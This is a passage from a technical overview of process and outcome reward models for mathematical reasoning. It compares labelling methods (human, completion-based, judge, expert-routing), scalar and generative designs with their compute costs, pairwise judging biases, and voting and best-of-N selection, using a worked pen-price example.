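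A scalar process model produces all the step scores in one pass over the solution, taking each score after the step's last token. To rank solutions, these scores must be combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. For B the product is 0.028. Multiplication slightly favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 4-step solution scores 0.92 and a 20-step one scores 0.67, although no step in either looks suspicious.

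### Correctness, value and progress

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct, or it can estimate the step's value, the policy's chance of reaching the right answer afterwards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for a different quantity:

progress = value after the step − value before the step

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage of an action. In the invented example below, the policy solves Ana's problem 80% of the time from the start.

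| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| "In cents, she pays with 5,000", written after "4 × 3 = 12" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| "4 × 3 = 14" | No | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| "2 × 5 = 8", written after "4 × 3 = 14" | No | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 |

The three measures disagree about the conversion to cents. Its correctness is 1 because it is true, and its value is 0.80 because the policy will probably still succeed. But its progress is negative, because mixing dollars and cents makes a mistake more likely. In the last row, the false product that cancels an earlier error makes the most progress of any step in the table, so progress, like value, cannot replace checking the arithmetic.

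Setlur and colleagues object to scoring steps by value because it gives a step credit for the steps before it. In their example, a beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring few. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can outrank one that raises it by 0.20 because it continues a more promising partial solution. The search then discards the other partial solution, including its useful step. To avoid this, they add a multiple of progress to the value.

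They also object to using correctness as the target, because a language model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. They want to reward whatever steps lead to it.

The progress a step makes depends on which policy's chance of success is measured. If it is the policy being trained, the update is identical to training on the final answer alone. Measured progress is close to zero for a very weak policy, which fails from nearly every step, and for a very strong one, which succeeds from nearly every step. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate policy, which they call the prover.

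One possible prover samples K solutions from the original policy and keeps the best. If the original policy succeeds with probability p and the prover always recognises a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.02 to 0.04. The policy's own progress is 0.02, but with K = 4 the prover's is 0.07, which is easier to detect. If a step raises p from 0.2 to 0.4, the prover's progress is 0.28 with K = 4 but less than 0.001 with K = 32, because with 32 samples the prover almost always succeeds with or without the step. This fits the finding that K should be more than 1 but not too large.

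Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, take nearly the opposite view. They think a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and a separate value model should predict future success. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone looking for the mistake in a proof needs to know whether each step is correct, while a search algorithm needs a way to choose where to continue. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that value models are particularly suitable for search.

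### Human labels

PRM800K is the main set of human step labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 101,599 solutions to MATH problems, and labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on them. Lightman and colleagues then removed quality-control items and labels for steps where the labeller could not complete the task, leaving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, but the paper defines "neutral" in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The instructions to labellers define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also moves the solution forward. By these instructions, "4 × 3 = 12" is positive and the conversion to cents is neutral, so the labels reflect the labeller's opinion about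 progress as well as correctness. Lightman and colleagues mostly discard that opinion by counting neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions. Counting them as negative instead changed the results by less than one percentage point.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. In an early phase, they judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This phase supplied about 5% of the labels. Many of its solutions went through long runs of reasonable steps without making progress, so the researchers switched to having labellers judge complete solutions and ended each task at the first step labelled negative.

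They also chose which solutions labellers saw. Their best process model at the time scored many candidates, and labellers received those with high scores but wrong final answers, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with a large process model as the labeller, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also skewed the dataset towards wrong final answers. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase end in the right answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Solutions like C, with wrong steps and a right answer, must therefore be scarce in PRM800K.

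### Labels from sampled completions

Math-Shepherd replaces human labellers with completions sampled from a language model called the completer. If 6 of 8 completions from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 6/8, or 0.75. Its hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

The surveys disagree about this method, but the original paper shows that its pipeline contains no symbolic tools. Wang and colleagues used Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, as the completer and sampled eight completions per step. They also tested two older labelling methods, which compare a step with reference solutions by matching numbers or by checking whether one sentence implies another. These may be the "consistency-checking heuristics" that Zheng and colleagues describe, but they were only baselines. Neither got more than 76% of the labels right, compared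 with 85% for completions.

A strong completer that starts from "4 × 3 = 14" may recheck the product in some of its attempts. If 3 of 8 completions reach the correct answer, 28, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks a false statement as correct in the training data. The opposite error occurs when a weak completer fails to finish a hard problem from a correct step.

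Changing the number of completions makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. The table shows this for two hypothetical steps, a wrong step from which 5% of completions succeed and a correct step on a hard problem from which 10% succeed.

| Completions | Chance that the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 | Chance that the correct step gets a hard label of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 66% |
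| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 16 | 56% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues saw the first of these effects when they compared hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. Agreement was 86% with four completions and fell with more, which they attributed to completions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Soft labels kept improving with more completions. With only 160 steps, the 86% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. GSM8K problems are also easy enough that a completer seldom fails from a correct step, so labels on harder problems are likely to be worse.

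### Finding the first error by halving

Sampling eight completions after every step is expensive, and most of the work is unnecessary if only the first error matters. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find it by binary search in a method called OmegaPRM. Take an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer:

1. Complete the solution from step 4. Some completions succeed, so the first error probably comes later.
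2. Complete it from step 6. Some still succeed.
3. Complete it from step 7. None succeeds, so step 7 gets the blame.

With eight completions at each point, this takes 24 completions instead of 64. In general, the number of points to check grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The search assumes that an error prevents later completions from reaching the correct answer. If the last line of solution C were changed to "50 − 22 = 38", the search would start after the two false products, where 95% of completions succeed, and treat every step up to that point as correct. It would then mark the last step as the error and never check "4 × 3 = 14".

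OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree and searches them for further errors. It prioritizes completions that reach a wrong answer from a promising partial solution, because the policy should have been able to avoid those mistakes. Luo and colleagues report getting 15 million labels from the same amount of computation that produced 200,000 with the step-by-step method, a 75-fold gain. Binary search on a 16-step solution accounts for only a fourfold saving. The rest presumably comes from reusing completions, in which case many labels belong to overlapping solutions and are less useful than the same number of independent ones. Luo and colleagues trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

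### Judges and formal checkers

A language model can also label steps by reading them, without any completions. Zhang and colleagues' judge prompt presents a solution in numbered paragraphs and tells the model to check each one in order, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error. The judge doesn't need an answer key and has no reason to accept C's false products just because 28 is right. However, the accuracy of its labels is limited by its own mathematical ability, and it may miss the same kinds of errors that the policy does.

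Formal checkers avoid the errors a judge can make, but only on statements they can process. Zheng and colleagues describe FoVer, which labels steps with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and Isabelle, which verifies formal proofs. A person or program still has to translate each step into formal language. Suppose a solution to Ana's problem takes $3 as the price of all four pens and writes "3 + 10 = 13". A tool that receives only the sum will accept it, because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is in the interpretation of the problem.

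### Comparing the labels

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team first trained process reward models on labels derived from completions. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and generated eight completions from every step. The models were disappointing, so in January 2025 the team published a comparison of completion, judge and human labels.

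They tested the 7-billion-parameter process models they trained on choosing the best of eight solutions, across seven mathematics benchmarks. They also used ProcessBench to test whether the models could find the first error in a solution or recognise that it has none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on solutions with errors and b is the accuracy on correct ones. A model therefore can't score well by approving or rejecting everything.

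| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of eight | F1, GSM8K problems | F1, olympiad problems | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

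Models trained on human labels were the best at finding errors, and they used the fewest samples. For choosing answers, human labels were the worst of the Qwen team's three main options, but the differences were small, and none of the models matched a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

Only the two middle rows compare labelling methods on the same solutions. The human-labelled data use different problems and solutions from a different model, so their ten-point lead over the judge's labels may not be due entirely to the human labelling. Prompted directly, the judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for the smaller process model trained on its labels.

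On the olympiad problems, the model trained on Qwen completions recognised only 41.3% of the correct solutions. The model trained on judge labels recognised 97.1% of them but found only 24.7% of the errors. The 41.3% figure would be expected if completers often fail to reach the right answer from good steps on hard problems, leaving many correct steps with a label of 0. On GSM8K, where completers rarely fail, the model trained on completions was the best in the table at finding errors.

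Since the two automatic methods fail differently, Zhang and colleagues combined them, calling the method consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the judge label and the completion label marked the same step as the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. Training on these worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on all the judge labels, and much better than training on all the completion labels.

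In a larger experiment, they filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million and compared hard with soft labels. The two performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterwards. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion before counting a step as correct, and every increase in the threshold made the models worse. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy on steps compared with 63.3% for hard ones, while Wang and colleagues saw no real difference. Filtering may explain part of the conflict. Once a judge has confirmed that a step is right, a soft label of 0.4 mostly reflects how hard the rest of the problem is, which is noise for a model that should judge correctness. Luo and colleagues had no judge to remove the false hard labels.

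The final Qwen models combine completions, hard labels and consensus filtering.

| Model | Best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome model | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | – | 87.9 |

The 72-billion-parameter outcome model chose answers almost as well as the process model of the same size, but was far worse at locating errors. The two process models were the best open ones at the time, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, outperformed both at finding errors on ProcessBench.

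Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at solutions like C, which reach the right answer through a wrong step. The model that Math-Shepherd's developers trained on their data located the error in 13.9% of these solutions, the Qwen model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the final 7- and 72-billion-parameter models in 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages weight four problem sets equally, although one has only seven such solutions. Without that set, the final models' figures rise to 57.5% and 67.9%, which widens the larger model's lead.

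Several open process reward models had in effect become outcome models. For four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The product and the minimum of the step scores both depend heavily on the lowest score, so the final answer largely decided how solutions were ranked.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Suppose a model trained on completions gives the steps of solution A values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. The last value already accounts for the whole solution, so multiplying all four lowers the score to 0.84 for no good reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

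A correctness model can be a poor estimator of value. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) found that the process model paired with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct estimates the value of partial solutions poorly and becomes less reliable deeper into a solution. Some mismatch is expected because the model's developers filtered its labels to reflect correctness.

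### Process models that write their checks

Generative process models write an analysis of each step before scoring it. Zheng and colleagues give a training loss for these models with two parts, one for reproducing a reference analysis and the other, the cross-entropy above, for predicting the step's label.

ThinkPRM needs few labels because it starts from a language model that can already reason. Another reasoning model wrote checks of solutions, and only those whose step verdicts agreed with the human labels in PRM800K were kept. About 1,000 of these checks were enough for fine-tuning, covering some 8,000 step labels, or about 1% of PRM800K. The human labels serve only to filter the checks, so the approach depends on having a model that often checks solutions correctly without being trained to do so.

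GenPRM adds code to its written analysis and runs the code before giving a verdict, which guards against arithmetic errors in the check. Its labels compare the success rate of completions after a step with the rate before it, so they are closer to measuring progress than value.

StepWiser also trains on changes in success rates, but with reinforcement learning. Its judge writes an analysis and a verdict for each part of a solution, and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label derived from completions, so training doesn't need reference analyses. The labels can still be wrong. A judge that correctly rejects "2 × 5 = 8" in solution C would get no reward if the label were based on the success rate's jump from 5% to 95%.

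### What counts as a step

Ana's problem has four obvious steps, but most text has no agreed division into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that generated their solutions to put each step on a new line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, so the size of a step depends on where the model that wrote the solution puts them.

Luo and colleagues ignore the meaning of the text when dividing solutions into steps. Their search stops when a piece is shorter than one sixteenth of the average solution, even mid-sentence. They suspect that meaningful boundaries are unnecessary, partly because many of Math-Shepherd's steps aren't coherent units either. The process model they trained this way worked well, which supports their suspicion, but they changed the labelling method at the same time.

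Zheng and colleagues describe AdaptiveStep as using the model's confidence to place step boundaries, with finer divisions where the reasoning is uncertain. StepWiser instead trains the policy to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks.

Moving the step boundaries can change a label even if the text stays the same. If both false products in C are on one line, completions from the end of that line succeed 95% of the time. The value before the line was 0.80, so a label based on value or progress marks the line as good, and the sharp drop after "4 × 3 = 14" is no longer visible. A correctness label still marks the line as wrong but locates the error less precisely.

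Self-correction is awkward for any of these schemes. If a model writes "4 × 3 = 14. No, that should be 12", a labeller who stops at the first error rejects a solution that the model has already corrected. Treating the two sentences as one step avoids this, but only if whoever divides the solution into steps knows that a correction follows.

### Labels from expert routing

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, label steps without human annotators, completions or an answer key. They use a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks (experts). The router assigns every expert a probability. Deng and colleagues add up the probabilities of the chosen experts, rescale and average the totals across layers, and treat the result as a sign of the model's confidence at that token.

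For each step they compute the average of this quantity over all tokens (M), its average over the tokens at the beginning (H), and its standard deviation within the step (D). After rescaling each one from 0 to 1 across the steps of the solution, they calculate

confidence = M + H − D

so a step scores well if the routing is concentrated and steady. A 7-billion-parameter model then learns to predict this number from the text alone, using squared error. The result, RoCo-PRM, can score solutions from models that have no experts.

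The signs in the formula come from correlations with existing process models' ratings of the same steps. Routing statistics also predicted bad steps better than the model's token probabilities did in 13 of 18 comparisons. But process models also determined which steps counted as bad in those tests, so the results show agreement with earlier process models, not necessarily accuracy.

Deng and colleagues tested RoCo-PRM by having it pick the lowest-scoring step in a solution and letting the policy rewrite everything from that point. It was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of five policies and six benchmarks, which included mathematics, code and instruction following. Its average lead over the strongest competing process model was between 1.4 and 1.7 points. The competitors were a model trained on completions and one that scores steps by how much information they carry about the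 answer. A competitor with judge-confirmed labels like Qwen's would have been a harder test, and all five policies were small models from 2024.

The rescaling makes labels comparable only within a solution. If M is 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.71 over the four steps of solution A, rescaling turns the first value into 0 and the second into 1, although they hardly differ. Even a solution without errors therefore gets a 0 for its least confident step, and a score of 0.5 in one solution need not mean the same as 0.5 in another. The labels are acceptable for deciding where to start rewriting a solution, but they are not a sound basis for deciding whether it needs rewriting or for ranking A above C.

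## Choosing between scalar and generative designs

RoCo-PRM scores steps without writing anything, while ThinkPRM and GenPRM write out a check before scoring. Developers of outcome models face the same choice. Liu and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which scalar models cost less to run and usually less to train, while generative models produce explanations for their judgements and usually perform better on unfamiliar inputs.

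Generative reward models are more interpretable than scalar ones, but this advantage is limited because they often reach the right verdict for reasons that experts don't share. The case for using them therefore depends mainly on whether they are accurate enough to justify the extra compute.

### Accuracy with the same base model

A fair test uses the same base model for both designs. Liu and colleagues collect nine such comparisons from *Generative Verifiers* and the paper on ThinkPRM. In each, the reward model either selects from a policy's solutions or guides its search, and the result is the percentage of problems solved. The sign ≈ marks values that Liu and colleagues read off published figures.

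| Paper | Task | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Verifiers | Algorithmic puzzles | ≈37 | 45.3 |
| Generative Verifiers | GSM8K | ≈91 | 93.4 |
| Generative Verifiers | MATH500 (unfamiliar) | ≈39 | 44.6 |
| Generative Verifiers | MMLU, multiple-choice questions (unfamiliar) | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| ThinkPRM | MATH500, best of 32 | ≈80 | ≈87 |
| ThinkPRM | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | ≈30 | ≈33 |
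| ThinkPRM | MATH500, beam search | ≈65 | ≈68 |
| ThinkPRM | GPQA, physics questions (unfamiliar) | ≈64 | ≈73 |
| ThinkPRM | LiveCodeBench, programming (unfamiliar) | ≈62 | ≈66 |

The generative model scores higher in all nine comparisons, by about five points on average, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Thirteen of the 18 values were read from graphs, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth about three points. The developers of the generative models ran both sets of experiments. *Generative Verifiers* also let its model write 32 critiques of each solution, while the scalar model read each solution once.

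Generative models lead scalar models by an average of 4.7 points on familiar tasks and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones. These results support the claim that generative models are more accurate, but are little evidence that they generalise particularly well.

Comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to generative models, although developers of such models ran these too. *RRC* trained both designs from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs of responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this to the use of verdict probabilities as rewards, but it proposes a replacement for them and so benefits from showing that they work badly.

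*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two kinds of trained 4-billion-parameter judge as sources of reward. One reasons before giving its verdict, while the other gives only the verdict, which makes it close to a scalar model. The best policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached an Elo rating of 961, compared with 803 for the best policy trained with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 71% of comparisons. Reasoning judges produced better policies only when the judges had not been trained for the task.

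Results for published models are also mixed. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The generative J1 scored higher than the scalar INF-ORM on RM-Bench (82.7 against 73.8) but lower on JudgeBench (60.0 against 70.2). The two models were trained on different data, which could explain either gap.

### The cost of a critique

Suppose a policy writes 32 solutions of 500 tokens each. A scalar model scores them in 32 forward passes, reading 16,000 tokens in total, not counting the prompt. A generative model that samples eight 1,000-token critiques per solution must read the solutions and also write 32 × 8 × 1,000 = 256,000 tokens.

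A language model with P parameters performs roughly 2P arithmetic operations per token. For models of the same size, the generative design takes 272,000/16,000 = 17 times as much computation as the scalar design. The delay can increase by a larger factor, because a model processes all the tokens of a solution at once but generates a critique one token at a time. Even if all 256 critiques run in parallel, they take 1,000 consecutive steps.

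The reported difference in speed between scalar and generative models varies widely. Liu and colleagues' survey cites timings from work on the Structural Reward Model, in which a scalar model scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and a generative one took 92.5 seconds. Another comparison in the survey gives less than 0.1 seconds per task for scalar models and more than 10 seconds for generative ones.

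Liu and colleagues also give a 900-fold difference between RM-R1, which writes about 900 tokens per judgement on RewardBench, and a model that writes only one, but this ratio counts only output tokens. If the prompt and responses contain 1,000 tokens, the models process 1,900 and 1,001 tokens, so at equal size their computation differs only about twofold.

The compute needed to train a reward model depends more on the training method than on the form of the output. Liu and colleagues found reported figures from a few GPU-hours to several thousand. ThinkPRM, a generative model fine-tuned on a small dataset, is near the bottom of this range, while DeepSeek-GRM, which is trained by reinforcement learning, is among the more compute-intensive models.

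### More solutions or more critiques

The computation spent on critiques could instead pay for more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options using the same language model to write solutions and critiques. They measured cost in units of one solution:

C = S(1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques per solution, and λ the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. In the example above, C = 32 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 544, so the same budget could generate 544 solutions without critiques. A program can choose among them without a reward model by taking a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer.

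Counting only solutions leaves out the compute spent on critiques. With 32 critiques per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But its critiques could be twice as long as its solutions, so each checked solution took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. With equal compute, majority voting did better until the compute budget became large.

The table gives computation as a multiple of what voting used. "Fine-tuned" means that Singhi and colleagues trained the model to write critiques.

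| Model | Problems | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
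| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Critiques became worthwhile once voting over more solutions stopped helping, at around 128 solutions. They helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The overall gains are small and imprecise, since the MATH tests used 128 problems and a 3.8% gain is about five of them.

For a developer who does use critiques, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With 16 times the compute, the best split is about five times as many solutions and three times as many critiques of each.

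The experiment compared generative verification with voting, so it doesn't show that a scalar model would beat a generative one. By the same accounting, a scalar model of equal size would add only the computation needed to read each solution, for a total of about 64 units in the example instead of 544. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it can't choose between drafts of an email. A better verifier makes verification more competitive with voting, since the fine-tuned models needed up to 16 times less computation than prompted ones to reach the same accuracy.

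### Critiques only for close calls

Many comparisons are too easy to need a critique. CAMEL, the 14-billion-parameter judge that Zhu and colleagues developed, first chooses between two responses with a single token. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts:

c = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

If c reaches a threshold, the model keeps its first verdict. Otherwise it writes a reflection and then gives a final verdict. The default threshold is 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so the model keeps its first verdict only if that verdict has a probability of at least 99.3%. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, c is only 2.2, so the model writes a reflection.

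A model could learn to always defend its first verdict. To prevent this, training presents every pair twice, once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B, and rewards only the final verdict. In one of the two cases, the model has to reverse the first verdict to get the reward.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
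| Reflection when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Reflection every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The 82.9% in the abstract is for the version that always reflects, but reflecting only when unsure still gives about 70% of the improvement. The state-of-the-art claim is doubtful because the comparison omits the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the best of which scored much higher on JudgeBench in its developers' own tests.

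In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the same base model without the forced verdicts, then tested it with and without written reflection. Reflection raised its JudgeBench score from 62.9 to 74.2, but barely changed RM-Bench (83.5 to 84.0) and lowered RewardBench from 91.2 to 90.0. With reflection, it averaged 82.7, only 0.2 points below CAMEL, so the forced verdicts seem less crucial than they claim.

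Liu and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a scalar model ranks all the candidates and a generative model examines the uncertain or top-ranked ones. If only the best four of 32 solutions go forward, eight critiques of each take 32,000 tokens, compared with 256,000 for all 32. Neither arrangement catches mistakes that the scalar model makes confidently. For example, if the scalar model ranks the only correct solution tenth, that solution is never passed to the generative model.

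### Skill at solving and skill at judging

A prompted judge depends heavily on its base model. To measure how much, Liu and colleagues compared nine language models' ability to solve problems with their ability to judge whether solutions are correct, testing one model in two modes. The solving score averages results on two years of AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, and the judging scores cover other mathematics problems and code.

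| Model | Solving | Judging mathematics | Judging code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 65.8 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 60.6 | 71.1 | 79.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.3 | 73.7 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.4 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 25.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.9 | 56.6 | 59.2 |
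| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 60.0 | 65.9 |

Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between how well models solve problems and how well they judge, with one exception, GPT-4o, which they suspect had unusual training data or extra training in judging. GPT-4o is an exception only in mathematics, where it solves few problems but judges better than every model except o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judges code about as well as its coding ability would suggest.

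For mathematics, the correlation between solving and judging scores depends mostly on the models at the extremes. The six models from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode down to GPT-4o, excluding the 1.5-billion-parameter model, have solving scores from 18 to 66 but judging scores from 69 to 76. The weakest judges may have no skill. If each of the ten entries contributed the same number of solutions, a judge that approved every mathematics solution would score about 61%, more than either Llama-3.1-8B or the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

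These models date from 2024 and 2025, but developers can still replace a prompted judge's base model as soon as a better one appears. A scalar model has to be retrained on the new base.

### One response or two

Scalar models such as PairRM can compare responses in pairs, and so can generative ones. Pointwise scoring is more convenient because a program can store each score and reuse it, and most reinforcement learning algorithms expect one number per response. Choosing the best of 16 candidates takes this many calls to the reward model:

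| Method | Calls | Calls with both orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 16 | – | A score for every response |
| Knockout tournament | 15 | 30 | A winner |
| Compare every pair | 120 | 240 | Wins and losses for every pair |

A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 matches, because each match eliminates one candidate. Each match compares two responses, so the model processes 30 in all, compared with 16 for pointwise scoring. Comparing every pair takes 16 × 15/2 = 120 calls, and doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples that.

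Pairwise scoring can be worth the extra computation because it doesn't require a consistent absolute scale. A pointwise judge might give solutions A and C to Ana's problem the same high mark, since both end in 28. A pairwise judge compares "4 × 3 = 12" in one solution with "4 × 3 = 14" in the other and only has to decide which is right.

PairJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model, applies this idea to mathematics. It learned from 432,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Given two solutions, it writes out its reasoning and picks one, which advances to the next round of a knockout tournament. Liu and colleagues report substantial gains over other reward models on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, particularly on harder problems.

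A knockout tournament is less reliable than its individual matches. A candidate must win four matches to win a 16-candidate tournament, so if the judge picks the better response 90% of the time, the best candidate wins with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. This matters less in mathematics when several candidates are correct, because any of them is acceptable.

If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout tournament depends on the draw. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever response sits out the first match then wins the tournament. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C.

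Pairwise judges can also favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose A is better than C by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the judge adds 1 to whichever response comes first. It then prefers A 82% of the time when A comes first and only 38% of the time when A comes second. Converting these probabilities back to score differences gives 1.5 and −0.5, which average to the correct 0.5. If A were better by 3, the judge would choose it at least 88% of the time in either order. This fits the finding that position bias is worst when responses are close in quality.

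Showing a judge each pair in both orders doubles the computation and does not correct self-preference bias, the judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Pan and colleagues list both this bias and position bias among the weaknesses of rewards from AI models.

### Which conditions favour which design

The choice often depends on the number of judgements needed. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 updates, 128 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt needs about two million scores. At the Structural Reward Model's timings, that takes about 11 hours with the scalar model and 53 with the generative one. Since there is only weak evidence that written reasoning helps in this setting, a pointwise scalar model is the better default for training on preferences. It is also the better default for filtering large datasets, as long as there is enough preference data close to the intended use.

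Generative models are more suitable for a few difficult judgements, such as choosing among a handful of solutions to a hard problem. They also suit tasks whose criteria change often, because a developer can rewrite a prompt or rubric without collecting new preference data. Pairwise comparison is most useful for a small number of candidates of similar quality, especially in open-ended writing, where an absolute score means little.

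If the task has short final answers and the budget covers fewer than about 100 solutions, a developer should try majority voting before using critiques. If some comparisons are easy and others hard, a sensible compromise is to score them all quickly and generate critiques only for the close calls, but the developer needs to check how often the confident scores are wrong.

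## Selecting answers and guiding search at test time

Majority voting is hard to beat on a small compute budget because it uses all the compute to generate solutions rather than check them. But it considers only each solution's final answer. A reward model can replace the vote or weight it, and a process reward model can also guide the policy during generation.

### Voting and best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring solution, and majority voting returns the most common final answer. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

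Suppose a policy writes six solutions to Ana's problem, and a reward model gives them these invented scores.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 28 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 22 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 38 because the policy makes the same subtraction error three times. Best-of-N returns 22 because the reward model scores too highly a solution that stops at the total instead of subtracting it from 50. Only weighted voting returns the right answer, 28, though with other scores it could have been the only method to fail.

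Weighted voting also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the best-of-N answer, but the totals become 3.8, 3.3 and 1.9, so weighted voting now returns 38. The scores should therefore be probabilities of correctness, as they were in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, with 96 solutions per problem, weighted voting had an error rate about one percentage point lower than best-of-N. Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting on harder problems and saw no noticeable improvement.

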